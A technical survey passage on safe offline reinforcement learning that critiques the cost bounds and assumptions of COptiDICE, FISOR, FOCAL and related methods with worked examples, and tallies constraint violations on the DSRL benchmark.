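The plain version of COptiDICE adjusts $\lambda$ by comparing the estimate $\mathbb{E}_{d^D}[w\,C]$ with $\kappa$. Lee and colleagues found that the resulting policies often exceeded the limit when run. They attributed this to the fact that a cost estimate, unlike a reward estimate, has to be right in absolute terms. Guo and colleagues later gave the same explanation for cost critics.

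If more reward is available at a higher cost, the multiplier brings the estimated cost up to the limit, so any underestimate puts the true cost above it. If overestimates and underestimates were equally likely, about half of all trained policies would exceed the limit. The true proportion is probably higher, because the optimizer favors state-action pairs whose estimated cost is low by chance.

Random outcomes add another error. The exact formula for $e$ averages over the possible next states, but the neural-network version uses only the next state in the log. Suppose cutting through succeeds in half the logged attempts, with an advantage of 0.1, and ends in a hazard in the other half, with an advantage of −0.3. The average is −0.1, so with $\alpha=0.1$ the exact weight is 0 and the policy should never cut through. The one-sample formula instead gives the successes a weight of 2 and the failures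 a weight of 0, so the policy imitates the successful attempts and the cost estimate leaves out the failures. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the one-sample version can be biased, though not when the environment is deterministic, as in the simulated robots they use.

### The worst cost that reweighting allows

The full version of COptiDICE replaces the cost estimate with a pessimistic one. It keeps $w$ fixed and looks for the distribution $\tilde p$ over logged samples that makes the policy look most costly:

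$$\max_{\tilde p}\;\mathbb{E}_{\tilde p}[w\,C]\quad\text{subject to}\quad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tilde p\,\|\,d^D)\le\epsilon,$$

together with a version of the flow constraint. The multiplier $\lambda$ now rises until this worst case is within the limit. Without the flow constraint, the worst distribution multiplies each sample's share by a factor proportional to $\exp(wC/\tau)$, where $\tau$ depends on $\epsilon$, so costly samples gain share and the rest lose it.

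Suppose one in ten logged transitions has a cost of 1, the rest have a cost of 0, and every weight is 1. The plain estimate is then 0.1. If we still ignore the flow constraint, $\epsilon=0.02$ allows each costly transition to count 1.65 times and each of the others 0.93 times, which raises the estimate to about 0.165. To meet a limit of 0.1, the policy's weight on costly transitions has to fall to about 0.61. Its plain estimate is then 0.061, which leaves a margin of about 0.04 for error.

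If the log contains no costly transitions, the worst case is 0 for every $\epsilon$, because reweighting zeros gives zero. A costly transition whose weight is 0 also contributes 0. Therefore, in the example of the lucky drivers, the full version can't restore the failures that the one-sample formula removed.

In the experiments on small random problems, Lee and colleagues set $\epsilon=0.1/N$, where $N$ is the number of logged episodes. For the same simplified example, that gives:

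| Logged episodes | $\epsilon$ | Worst case, one transition in ten costly | Worst case, no costly transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.145 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0 |
| 2,000 | 0.00005 | 0.103 | 0 |

The neural-network version also tends to set the bound too low. The bound contains the logarithm of an average over the whole log, and the program replaces that average with one over a batch of, for example, 1,024 samples. The logarithm of the batch average is lower, in expectation, than that of the full average. Lee and colleagues mention the bias but not its direction, and report that the approximation worked well in practice.

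### Sampling error, missing dangers and changed dynamics

The idea for the bound comes from *CoinDICE* (Dai, Nachum and colleagues, 2020), which computes confidence intervals for the value of a policy that nobody has run. The paper proves that if the allowed divergence is $\xi/n$, where $n$ is the number of logged samples and $\xi$ is a quantile of the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, the probability that the interval contains the true value approaches the intended level as $n$ grows. For 95% confidence, $\xi$ is 3.84.

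The confidence level for $\epsilon=0.1/N$ is unclear because it depends on what counts as a sample. If each episode is one sample, $\xi$ is 0.1 and the confidence is about 25%. If each transition is one sample and episodes last the full 50 steps, $\xi$ is 5 and the confidence is about 97%. The theorem requires independent samples, but transitions within an episode are not independent, so the effective level is probably between these two values.

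The theorem also applies only to a single policy fixed in advance. COptiDICE searches through many policies using the same log that supplies the bound, and the search favors policies whose bound happens to be too low. Dai and colleagues also recompute the weights for each reweighted version of the log, while COptiDICE reuses its existing weights, which is faster but not covered by the theorem. Lee and colleagues describe the bound as a way to make policies more cautious, with $\epsilon$ controlling how cautious, and do not claim a guarantee.

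Even the original intervals were less reliable with neural networks. On Reacher, a simulated robot arm, their coverage fell below the intended level, which Dai and colleagues attribute to optimization difficulties. To exclude the networks' approximation error, they had compared the intervals with the median estimate of many networks trained on the same log instead of the policy's true value, which made the test easier.

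The bound accounts for sampling error, the chance that a finite log has too few or too many costly transitions, but only if the log has at least one costly transition to reweight. If a log has ten independent transitions and no violations, the bound is 0, even though a true violation rate of 26% would produce such a log about one time in twenty.

A danger missing from the log is harmless if the policy never encounters it. Lee and colleagues show that when the log covers only some state-action pairs, COptiDICE in effect solves a smaller CMDP containing only those pairs. If nobody ever accelerated through the gap, the policy can't choose that action, so its unknown cost doesn't matter. This protection is exact in a small problem with a table of states and actions. In the continuous version, the policy is a mixture of five bell curves over actions, so it gives some probability to actions that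 nobody logged.

The protection fails on a wet floor, where braking may carry the car into a hazard that logged braking never led to. The distribution $\tilde p$ can change how often each logged next state follows an action, so it allows for some change in dynamics, but it cannot add a next state that the log doesn't contain. The allowance also shrinks as the log grows. If the wet floor raises the rate of violations from 0.10 to 0.13, the new rate is within the table's worst case for 10 episodes but above the worst case for 2,000. A narrower allowance is right for sampling error, which shrinks with more data, but more data doesn't reduce the change in dynamics caused by the wet floor.

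### Safe and unsafe logs in the experiments

Lee and colleagues first ran 10,000 experiments on randomly generated CMDPs, each with 50 states, four actions and a cost limit of 0.1. Each state and action led to one of four next states. One action always had zero cost, so a safe policy always existed. Only one state, which was hard to reach, gave a reward. The behaviour policy's true cost was either 0.09 or 0.11, just below or just above the limit. The logs held between 10 and 2,000 episodes.

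The COptiDICE paper compares its method with plain imitation and two other methods. One estimated the transition probabilities from the log and solved the estimated CMDP as if it were exact. The other, C-SPIBB, kept to the behaviour policy for rarely logged state-action pairs and added a Lagrange multiplier for cost.

When the behaviour policy was safe and the log was small, solving the estimated CMDP produced policies that severely violated the cost constraint, because they exploited state-action pairs whose estimates came from very little data. C-SPIBB and plain COptiDICE did better on both reward and cost, which suggests that staying close to the log helped. Full COptiDICE had even lower costs.

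When the behaviour policy was unsafe, with a cost only 10% above the limit, every method except full COptiDICE had severe violations. Full COptiDICE generally met the limit, but its reward was lower when the log was very small. Lee and colleagues conclude that staying close to an unsafe log can worsen violations even though it helps with reward. Xu and colleagues describe the same conflict for mixed logs.

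These results are averages over the 10,000 runs, so many individual policies could have costs above 0.1 even though the average is below it. Someone training a single policy from a single log would want to know how many do. The tests also used the same CMDP and starting state that produced the log, so they measure sampling error, which the bound is meant to account for.

Further tests varied the logs and the limit:

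- With the same logs and limits from 0.08 to 0.12, full COptiDICE stayed robust, while the other methods failed most clearly at the low limits.
- When safe and unsafe behaviour policies contributed 80% and 20% of the episodes, or the reverse, the results followed the majority and resembled those for a single policy.
- When the behaviour policy used only the cost-free action, no method could improve on it. With two or three actions in the log there was more room for improvement, and COptiDICE kept its advantage.

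The second set of experiments used four simulated robots from the Real-World RL suite: Cartpole, Walker, Quadruped and Humanoid. Each step that violated a safety rule, such as a limit on joint speed, had a cost of 1. The cost limit was 0.1 for the first two robots and 0.3 for the others. The logs held 1,000 or 5,000 episodes from policies saved during online training, and 80% of the episodes satisfied the cost limit.

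Imitation generally stayed within the limit but earned little reward. CRR, an offline method that ignores cost, earned much more but did not reliably meet the limit. Plain COptiDICE frequently violated it. The full version was more robust than the others and earned significantly more than imitation. Larger values of $\epsilon$ made it more cautious, as intended.

Lee and colleagues also tried logs with 50% and 20% safe episodes, but only on Walker. As the share of unsafe episodes rose, reward and cost rose for every method, including full COptiDICE. When most episodes were unsafe, the plain version had severe violations, while the full version was better at avoiding them. Each result averages five runs on one robot, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size. Kim and colleagues later retuned COptiDICE and trained it for longer, and its average cost exceeded the limit on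 25 of the 38 tasks in DSRL.

### Better rewards and broken cost estimates

OptiDICE earns less reward than newer offline methods on large continuous tasks. Several of its successors, called semi-gradient methods, train $\nu$ differently. The advantage $e$ contains both $\nu(s)$ and $\nu(s')$. OptiDICE adjusts the two together, whereas semi-gradient methods hold $\nu(s')$ fixed during each update, as ordinary critic training does. On one log for the Hopper robot, Kim and colleagues' simplified version, SemiDICE, scored 73.8 for reward, compared with 20.0 for OptiDICE.

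The change alters what the weights mean. Kim and colleagues prove that SemiDICE's weights satisfy $\sum_a w(s,a)\,\pi_\beta(a\mid s)=1$ in every state, where $\pi_\beta$ is the behaviour policy. The weights therefore describe how the new policy's actions differ from the log's within a state, but not how often the policy reaches that state. They also violate the flow constraint, so $\mathbb{E}_{d^D}[w\,C]$ is no longer a valid estimate of cost.

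Suppose the logged cars spend 1% of their steps at a fast bend, where each step has a cost of 1, and all other steps have a cost of 0. The new policy accelerates earlier and spends 20% of its steps at the bend, but chooses the same actions there as the logged cars. SemiDICE's weight at the bend is therefore 1, and the estimated cost is 0.01. Weights that satisfy the flow constraint would be 20 at the bend, giving the true cost of 0.20. With a limit of 0.1, the policy would pass based on SemiDICE's estimate even though its true cost is twice the limit.

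Kim and colleagues tested this on 300 random problems. OptiDICE's weights satisfied the flow constraint, but the semi-gradient methods' weights did not. The finding therefore doesn't apply to COptiDICE's own weights, but it rules out the obvious way of improving COptiDICE's reward. On three simulated robots, the typical error in SemiDICE's estimate of its own discounted return was between 88 and 112. The error fell to between 9 and 26 when Kim and colleagues calculated a separate weight for each state and multiplied it by SemiDICE's weight for the action. They measured errors in reward, not cost, but both estimates use the same weights.

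Their method, CORSDICE, uses the corrected weights to set $\lambda$. Its average cost was within the limit on all 38 DSRL tasks. However, they reported the agent with the highest reward among those that had stayed within the limit in simulation, and an operator who cannot try out policies could not select one this way. They used the same rule for COptiDICE, so comparing the two methods is more informative than CORSDICE's result alone. CORSDICE corrects only for how often the policy visits logged states, and the correction assumes that the environment responds as it did in the log.

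### How violations shrink as the log grows

None of this establishes how much data is enough. Koirala, Jiang and colleagues (2024) offer an answer for a different type of method in *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They train a variational autoencoder to generate actions like those in the log, with more weight on actions with low predicted cost. They then train a second network to find high-reward actions among those the autoencoder is likely to generate.

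Their first bound on violations doesn't depend on the size of the log. If the learned policy $\pi$ and the best safe policy $\pi^*$ are both close to the autoencoder's policy, with KL divergences of at most $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$, then

$$V_c^\pi\;\le\;\kappa+\sqrt2\,C_m\,\frac{\sqrt{\varepsilon_1}+\sqrt{\varepsilon_2}}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $V_c^\pi$ is the discounted cost and $C_m$ is the highest cost of a single step. Like the bound that Guo and colleagues prove, this one is very loose. With $C_m=1$, the $\gamma=0.99$ of their experiments and two equal divergences, it is informative only when each divergence is under about 0.00001.

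The second bound shrinks roughly as $N^{-1/4}$, where $N$ is now the number of logged samples. At that rate, halving the bound takes 16 times as much data. Koirala and colleagues require the log to contain at least some safe data, and their theorem states a faster rate, $N^{-(0.25+v)}$ for any positive $v$. The proof supports only $N^{-1/4}$, because it takes the square root of a sampling error that shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$. It also assumes that training can match the best safe policy exactly in the logged states, although nobody knows that policy.

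A more serious gap concerns which states the log covers. To convert an average over the states $\pi^*$ visits into an average over logged states, the proof must multiply each state's error by the ratio of how often $\pi^*$ visits that state to how often it appears in the log. Koirala and colleagues drop the ratio because its average is 1, but the average of a product does not generally equal the product of the averages. Suppose $\pi^*$ spends 20% of its time at a bend that makes up 1% of the log, and the learned policy is completely wrong there and perfect elsewhere. The average error is 0.01 over the log but 0.20 over the states $\pi^*$ visits. If the ratio has a known maximum, the bound still holds once it is multiplied by that maximum. If $\pi^*$ visits states that are absent from the log, the ratio has no maximum.

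Ko and colleagues make this condition explicit. Their algorithm, PDOCRL, optimizes the policy directly, which avoids weighted imitation. They assume a known upper bound on the ratio of an optimal policy's visits to the log's, and function classes that can represent the quantities involved. Under those assumptions, the policy nearly satisfies its constraints, and halving the error takes about four times as much data rather than 16 times as much.

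Both theorems apply to a policy running in the environment that produced the log. If the log comes from a dry floor and the policy is deployed on a wet one, adding another million dry-floor transitions brings the learned policy closer to the best policy for a dry floor, but neither theorem bounds its cost on the wet floor.

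## FISOR: learning which states can still be kept safe

CPQ and COptiDICE both limit an average cost, so they allow some violations. FISOR (Feasibility-guided Safe Offline RL), which Zheng and colleagues introduced in 2024, aims for none, so it has no cost limit to set. It estimates from the log which states a policy can still keep safe. It seeks reward in those states and tries to limit violations in the others.

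### The worst moment on the best path

The idea comes from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a part of control theory that works out from which states a system can avoid danger indefinitely. It starts with a function $h(s)$ that is positive when a state violates the safety condition and zero or negative otherwise. For a car approaching a wall, let $h$ be minus the distance to the wall in metres. It is −12 when the car is 12 m away, and it becomes positive if the car would overshoot the wall's position. The value of a state is then

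$$V_h^*(s)=\min_\pi\;\max_{t}\;h(s_t),\qquad s_0=s.$$

Each policy followed from $s$ reaches some highest $h$, and the value of $s$ is the lowest of these maxima across all policies. If this value is at or below 0, at least one policy avoids every violation, so the state is feasible. Otherwise, every policy violates the constraint at some point.

A car travelling at 10 m/s that can brake at 5 m/s² needs $10^2/(2\times5)=10$ m to stop. If it is 12 m from the wall, it can stop 2 m short, so the value is −2 and the state is feasible. This is true even if the driver is about to accelerate, because the value assumes the best policy from here on. If the car is 8 m from the wall, it would overshoot by 2 m even under full braking, so the value is +2, although the car has not hit anything yet. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* calls such states "safe-yet-infeasible".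 They are common in logs where a human operator stops a robot just before it collides.

Because the value is a maximum rather than a sum, it can be negative, and an estimate can then be wrong but still have the right sign. If the true value is −2 m, for example, an estimate that is off by 1 m is still negative. A limit of zero on total cost leaves no such margin. Zheng and colleagues tested how much this matters by replacing the reachability value in FISOR with an ordinary cost value on eight tasks. Reward fell on all eight. On CarRun, normalized reward dropped from 0.73 to −0.33, where 0 is the lowest-reward episode in the log. Normalized cost rose on six tasks, most sharply on DroneRun, from 0.55 to 5.12.

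### Learning the value from a log

Computing the value directly would mean trying out policies. FISOR instead updates a critic $Q_h(s,a)$, the value of taking action $a$ first and following the best path afterwards, from logged transitions:

$$Q_h(s,a)\;\leftarrow\;(1-\gamma)\,h(s)+\gamma\max\{h(s),\,V_h(s')\},\qquad V_h(s')=\min_{a'}Q_h(s',a').$$

Apart from the discount, this means that the worst moment from here is either now or later. The discount is there because, without it, a wrong estimate can satisfy the rule. For a parked car with $h=-1$ that stays where it is, the undiscounted rule is $V=\max\{-1,V\}$, which both $V=-1$ and $V=5$ satisfy. With $\gamma=0.99$, only $V=-1$ satisfies the rule. *λ-Reachability* (2026) explains that the discounted rule always has a single solution, which approaches the true value as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

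The DSRL logs contain costs but no distances, so Zheng and colleagues set $h$ to −1 for a safe state and 25 for a violation. With $\gamma=0.99$, a state $k$ steps before an unavoidable violation has a value of $26\times0.99^k-1$, which is 22.5 at ten steps and 8.5 at a hundred. The value falls below 0 at 325 steps, so FISOR treats an unavoidable violation 325 or more steps away as avoidable. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) criticizes discounted formulations that change the meaning of reachability in this way.

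The minimum over $a'$ is the dangerous part offline, because it picks out unlogged actions whose hazard the critic has underestimated. FISOR avoids the search by training a separate network $V_h(s)$ only on logged actions, with the loss

$$L(u)=|\tau-\mathbb{I}(u>0)|\,u^2,\qquad u=Q_h(s,a)-V_h(s),\qquad \tau=0.9.$$

The indicator $\mathbb{I}(u>0)$ is 1 if $u$ is positive and 0 otherwise. Logged actions with hazard values below the current estimate therefore count nine times as much as those above it, which pulls $V_h$ towards the safest logged action. This is the reverse of the expectile regression that existing offline methods use to approximate the highest reward.

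The loss pulls the estimate only part of the way toward the minimum. Suppose half the logged drivers braked in some state, with a value of −1, and half accelerated, with a value of 25. The true minimum is −1 and the plain average is 12. The loss gives $0.9\times(-1)+0.1\times25=1.6$, so FISOR would class the state as infeasible even though braking keeps it safe. With these values, about 74% of the logged actions must be safe before the estimate falls to 0 and the state counts as feasible. Errors of this kind reduce reward rather than safety. Zheng and colleagues found that smaller values of $\tau$ shrink the estimated safe region.

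### Two rules for choosing actions

FISOR trains the critics for hazard and reward separately, then builds the policy by reweighting the behaviour policy $\pi_\beta$:

$$\pi(a\mid s)\propto\pi_\beta(a\mid s)\,w(s,a),\qquad
w(s,a)=\begin{cases}e^{3A_r(s,a)}\;\mathbb{I}\big(Q_h(s,a)\le0\big)&\text{if }V_h(s)\le0,\\ e^{-5A_h(s,a)}&\text{if }V_h(s)>0.\end{cases}$$

The advantage $A_r=Q_r-V_r$ is how much more future reward an action brings than the state's usual value, and $A_h=Q_h-V_h$ is the same comparison for hazard. In a feasible state, the policy drops every action that would lead out of the feasible region and prefers high reward among the rest. In an infeasible state, it ignores reward and prefers the action with the lowest hazard value. This division comes from reachability-constrained reinforcement learning, an online method from 2022. *Safe Score Matching* (2026) explains that the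 division gives the policy a goal in states where the original constraint cannot be satisfied.

Take three equally common logged actions in a feasible state:

| Logged action | Hazard value $Q_h$ | Reward advantage $A_r$ | Weight | Probability under the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go wide round the hazards | −0.8 | 0.1 | 1.35 | 29% |
| Pass close to them | −0.3 | 0.4 | 3.32 | 71% |
| Cut through | 12 | 0.9 | 0 | 0% |

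The policy is a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into an action over several small steps. If half the drivers in a log swerved left and half swerved right, the model can represent both actions. A single bell curve fitted to that log would be centred on driving straight ahead. When Zheng and colleagues replaced the diffusion model with a bell curve, the policy exceeded the limit on five of six car-navigation tasks.

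At run time FISOR draws 16 actions from the policy and executes the one with the lowest $Q_h$. In the table, most of the policy's draws pass close to the hazards, but in 99.6% of cases at least one of the 16 goes wide, and FISOR executes it. This selection almost eliminates the reward preference that training produced. As expected, Zheng and colleagues report that drawing more candidates makes the behaviour more conservative.

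Training the reward critic separately also hurts reward. The critic learns from the whole log, including the drivers who cut through hazards, so at an earlier junction it may rate the road that leads to the gap higher. That road is still feasible, because the car can stop before the gap. When the car gets there, the hazard filter blocks the way through and the car has to turn back. CPQ avoids this by applying its filter inside the reward update. Zheng and colleagues prove that the reward objective and the safety constraint each have the right solution separately, but this doesn't guarantee that combining them gives the best safe policy. In *EpiFlow*, Tayal, Tayal and Prakash (2026) make a similar criticism of methods that switch between separately trained reward and safety values. They reran FISOR from 500 safe starting states per task and found it safe but conservative.

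### The same car on ice

On ice, the car might manage only 2 m/s² of braking. From 10 m/s it now needs 25 m to stop.

| Distance to the wall at 10 m/s | Value on a dry road | Value on ice |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m | −20 | −5 |
| 12 m | −2 | 13 |
| 8 m | 2 | 17 |

If the log comes from a dry road, the learned value 12 m from the wall is still −2 when the car is on ice. FISOR therefore classes the state as feasible and keeps maximizing reward, although the car would have had to brake at least 13 m earlier to stop in time. Even with full braking from this point, the car hits the wall at about 7.2 m/s.

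The log may contain thousands of cars at 10 m/s and 12 m from a wall, and the sensors report speed and distance but not friction, so a detector for out-of-distribution (OOD) states or actions would not flag this state. The estimate corrects itself as the car slides, because the car is soon going faster than a car braking on a dry road would be at that distance. In this example, the dry-road value turns positive after 3.3 m of braking on ice, when the car is still going 9.3 m/s. FISOR then switches to its rule for limiting harm, which calls for the braking that the car is already doing.

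Control theory has a version of reachability that handles this. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as a game in which the controller picks actions and an opponent picks disturbances. If the opponent can reduce the braking to 2 m/s², the state at 12 m is infeasible even on a dry day, and the car has to start braking at 25 m, which is earlier than a dry road requires. FISOR's definition has no such opponent, and adding one is difficult offline. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, notes that learning methods need an additional model or a separate disturbance policy to include one. A more basic obstacle, which Tayal and colleagues point out, is that a log records only one next state per transition, so it can't be used to determine the worst that could have followed.

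FISOR can miss a rare danger even when it is in the log, because a critic trained with squared error learns the average outcome of an action. If a single step has a 3% chance of ending in a hazard and otherwise leads somewhere completely safe, its value is about −0.23, which counts as feasible. The step stops counting as feasible only when that chance reaches about 3.9%. In a random environment, the hard constraint therefore tolerates small one-off risks, and the size of the risk it tolerates depends on the choice of 25 as the value of a violation. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that disturbances and probabilistic constraints can be challenging for FISOR because they may affect the networks' estimates.

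### Low average costs, but rarely zero

Zheng and colleagues tested FISOR with the same settings on 26 DSRL tasks. They used a cost limit only for scoring, set at 10 in the Safety-Gymnasium tasks and 5 in the others. FISOR was the only one of the seven methods they compared whose normalized cost was below 1 on every task. Its normalized cost averaged 0.35 on Safety-Gymnasium, 0.10 on Bullet-Safety-Gym and 0.25 on the MetaDrive driving tasks.

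This is a very good result by the usual scoring, but FISOR's stated aim is zero violations, and only seven of the 26 tasks have a mean cost of 0.00. The normalized cost of 0.89 on CarPush2 means about 8.9 cost units per episode, and the figure for CarGoal1 is 8.3. Single episodes may be much worse than these averages.

Each score averages 20 episodes from each of three training runs, so it can be within the limit even if one run exceeds it. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* lists the same FISOR means for the tasks both papers cover and adds standard deviations across runs. For CarGoal1, the mean is 0.83 and the standard deviation is 0.57. Three numbers with that mean and standard deviation must include at least one above 1.1, so at least one of the three policies exceeded the limit. Even a mean of 0.00 does not rule out occasional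 violations, since they could easily be absent from 20 episodes per run.

In some of FISOR's safest results, the agent drives or swims very little. On SwimmerVel, FISOR has a cost of 0.00 and a reward of −0.04, slightly below the lowest reward of any episode in the log.

Reachability alone doesn't explain FISOR's low costs. Zheng and colleagues adapted the online method from 2022 to fixed logs by adding a penalty for departing from logged actions. The adapted method uses the same kind of hazard value but trains the critics, the policy and a Lagrange multiplier together. Its average normalized cost on the Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks was 17.13, compared with FISOR's 0.10. Training the parts separately, as FISOR does, seems to matter at least as much as the definition of safety.

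### Starting or ending up in an infeasible state

To test the rule for infeasible states, Zheng and colleagues set its weight to zero, so that the policy learned only from feasible ones.

| Task | Normalized cost without the rule | Full FISOR |
|---|---|---|
| CarButton1 | 4.61 | 0.26 |
| CarButton2 | 6.53 | 0.58 |
| CarPush1 | 0.86 | 0.28 |
| CarPush2 | 3.10 | 0.89 |
| CarGoal1 | 4.00 | 0.83 |
| CarGoal2 | 5.46 | 0.33 |

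A policy that stayed in feasible states would never use the rule, and removing it would change little. The large differences suggest that these cars are regularly in states that FISOR classes as infeasible, because they either start there or drift there. What a policy learned for those states therefore matters a great deal if it is deployed where episodes may begin in danger. Zheng and colleagues show cars in a simple navigation task that start in infeasible states, leave them and then drive safely to the goal. However, the benchmark scores do not separate starts in infeasible states from later mistakes, and the rerun by Tayal and colleagues uses only safe starts.

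It is less clear that the preference for low hazard causes the improvement. When logged actions in infeasible states get zero weight, the policy has no training in those states, much like the gap that zero weights can leave in COptiDICE. Part of the improvement may come from having any logged behaviour to copy there. A variant that gave every logged action in those states a weight of 1 would separate the two effects.

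Inside a hazard, $h$ is already at its maximum of 25, so the update gives every action a value of 25, whether it leads out or further in. With exact critics, $A_h$ is then 0 and every weight is 1, so the policy copies the logged actions. The rule favors some actions over others only before a violation, when it gives more weight to those that postpone it. Learned critics are inexact and may well give lower values near the edge of a hazard, but nothing in the objective rewards the car for getting out sooner.

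### Logs that contain few violations

Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that FISOR's safety argument needs an upper bound on the ratio of the policy's visits to the log's, a coverage condition like the one in Ko and colleagues' theorem. They add that FISOR may not reach zero violations on some tasks because keeping a policy within the log's coverage is a long-standing problem and limited data yields only near-optimal values. Tayal and colleagues' method still incurs small costs on some tasks where FISOR does too, and they likewise attribute their method's costs to sparse data near the boundary between safe and unsafe states.

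The amount of data seems to matter less than its contents. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, FISOR still met the limits with a tenth of the data, though its costs rose a little. In the latent-guidance paper, FISOR's normalized cost on AntRun rose from 0.03 with the full log to 0.22 with half and 0.67 with a quarter, but its cost stayed below 0.1 on three other tasks.

Removing the violations from the logs has a far larger effect. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* trained FISOR on 17 Safety-Gymnasium logs after deleting every unsafe transition. FISOR exceeded the limit on all 17, with an average normalized cost of 10.70, or 107 cost units per episode. Plain imitation of the same logs averaged 4.44.

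This follows from the update rule. If $h$ is −1 in every logged state, the only solution is a value of −1 everywhere. Every state then counts as feasible, the filter removes nothing, and the 16 candidates differ only by the critic's errors. FISOR then optimizes only for reward, so it can't learn which states are unsafe from the log of an operator with no recorded violations.

The paper's remedy, PROCO, supplies the missing violations artificially. A language model writes a deliberately strict cost function from a description of the danger, and PROCO checks it against 100 real unsafe transitions. Several environment models learned from the log then generate short imaginary episodes that end in violations. When the models predict different next states, PROCO uses the state with the highest hazard value. With these additions, FISOR met the limit on 15 of the 17 tasks and its average cost fell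 to 0.60, but its average reward also fell, from 0.50 to 0.14. The differences between predictions provide some of the pessimism that the game against an opponent would, but if all the models learned from a dry road, nothing in their data would lead them to predict ice.

### Latent feasibility guidance

FOCAL, a later method from the paper on latent feasibility guidance, keeps FISOR's hazard critics, including the values −1 and 25, but changes how the policy uses them. It replaces the diffusion model with a conditional variational autoencoder, which decodes a random code into an action in one pass. On one task, FOCAL took 1.43 seconds for 1,000 steps, compared with about 18 for FISOR.

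Training also drops the exponential weights. If a critic overestimates an advantage by 0.5, FISOR's factor of 3 makes the weight 4.5 times too large. FOCAL moves each reconstructed action $\hat a$ directly in the direction that the relevant critic favors. For a logged action $a$ it minimizes

$$\|a-\hat a\|^2-\lambda_r Q_r(s,\hat a)\;\;\text{(feasible)}\qquad\text{or}\qquad\|a-\hat a\|^2+\lambda_h Q_h(s,\hat a)\;\;\text{(infeasible)}.$$

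The squared distance keeps the result close to the log, and $\lambda_r$ and $\lambda_h$ set how far it may move. FOCAL skips logged actions that would leave the feasible region. The paper proves that under this rule the variance of the policy update grows linearly with the variance of the critic's error, rather than exponentially as it does with unclipped weights. FISOR prevents the exponential growth by clipping its weights, but this gives the same weight to every action whose unclipped weight exceeds the cap.

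FOCAL applies its "latent guidance" at run time. It draws its random codes from a bell curve whose width is $-V_h(s)$, kept between 0.1 and 1. Far from danger, at a value of −1, the width is 1 and the candidate actions vary widely. At −0.3 the width is 0.3, and in infeasible states it is 0.1, which keeps all the candidates close to the most typical action. FOCAL draws 16 candidates, discards those with a positive hazard value and takes the one with the highest predicted reward. If none passes, it takes the safest, as FISOR always does. Choosing by reward recovers some of the reward FISOR gives up, but it depends more on the hazard estimate having the right sign. On an icy road, a hazard value learned from dry-road data would allow both the wider variety of actions and the choice by reward.

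FOCAL's normalized cost was below 1 on all 26 tasks in its tests, with the same limits as FISOR's. Those tests used Hopper and Walker2d in place of the two CarPush tasks, one of which gave FISOR its highest cost. FOCAL earned more reward than FISOR on average in Safety-Gymnasium (0.47 against 0.33) and Bullet-Safety-Gym (0.54 against 0.39). In MetaDrive the rewards were nearly equal, but FOCAL's cost was 0.70 against FISOR's 0.25. Ten of FOCAL's 26 mean costs were 0.00. On CarGoal2 its mean cost was 0.65 with a standard deviation of 1.10, so one of the three runs must have had a cost of about 1.9 and the other two costs close to zero.

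In an ablation on CarGoal1, fixed widths of 1, 0.5 and 0.1 gave costs of 1.63, 1.36 and 1.43, while the adaptive width gave 0.80. The adaptive width varies between 0.1 and 1, so it is odd that it did so much better than both ends of its range. Some of the difference may be chance, since the full method's cost on this task has a standard deviation of 0.33 across runs.

The paper's most useful measurement is probably its check of the hazard critic, which compared the critic's estimate for each executed action in the test episodes with what happened afterwards. On the three tasks with violations, the critic had classed the action as feasible in 12.5% to 25.7% of the steps that were followed by a violation. Across all five tasks, it had classed 9% to 32% of the safe steps as infeasible. Not all of these mismatches are critic errors, since the policy can make a mistake after a correctly rated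 action. Still, they occurred in the same, unchanged environments that produced the logs.

One of the three tasks was CarCircle, which has a mean cost of 0.00 in the main results. The reported error rates imply that a violation followed roughly 970 of the 6,000 steps in the check. At 300 steps per episode, at least four of the 20 episodes must have contained a violation. That would make the run's normalized cost at least 0.04, so the check presumably used a different run from the main results. The paper concludes that FOCAL provides no state-wise safety guarantee at deployment.

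## The DSRL benchmark: how often trained policies exceed their limits

Researchers have to measure how often a trained policy exceeds its cost limit, because the theorems about CPQ, COptiDICE and FISOR do not establish it. Most of the measurements come from DSRL, the benchmark by Liu and colleagues, and from later papers that reuse its logs with stricter limits.

### How the benchmark makes its logs and scores a policy

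DSRL has 38 tasks in three simulators. Safety-Gymnasium supplies 21. In 16 of these, a point robot or a car navigates among hazards or boundaries, and in the other five, a walking or swimming robot must stay below a speed limit. Bullet-Safety-Gym supplies eight tasks, in which balls, cars, drones and ant-like robots run or circle within boundaries. The other nine are MetaDrive driving tasks, in which the car incurs costs for collisions, leaving the road and speeding.

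Liu and colleagues generated the logs for the robot tasks by training policies online with several safe-learning algorithms while gradually raising or lowering the cost limit, which produced careful, reckless and intermediate behaviour. For MetaDrive, they varied the aggressiveness of a standard driver model. They then plotted every episode by total reward and total cost, and deleted some episodes wherever many clustered together. More than 75,000 episodes remain, spread widely over the plot. An operator's own log would probably be concentrated in a smaller part of the plot, because most drivers in one company behave in much the same way, and in this respect it would be harder to learn from than the benchmark.

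Each method is trained with three cost limits and three random seeds. The limits are 10, 20 and 40 in Bullet-Safety-Gym and MetaDrive, and 20, 40 and 80 in Safety-Gymnasium. Every combination of limit and seed runs for 20 episodes in the simulator, and the published score is the mean normalized cost over all 180 episodes.

### How many tasks each method fails

The table counts the tasks on which that mean is above 1.

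| Method | Safety-Gymnasium (21) | Bullet-Safety-Gym (8) | MetaDrive (9) | All (38) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of the whole log | 15 | 7 | 9 | 31 |
| COptiDICE | 15 | 6 | 9 | 30 |
| BCQ-Lag | 15 | 7 | 8 | 30 |
| BEAR-Lag | 17 | 7 | 0 | 24 |
| CPQ | 14 | 4 | 0 | 18 |
| CDT | 12 | 3 | 2 | 17 |
| Imitation of safe episodes only | 4 | 2 | 1 | 7 |

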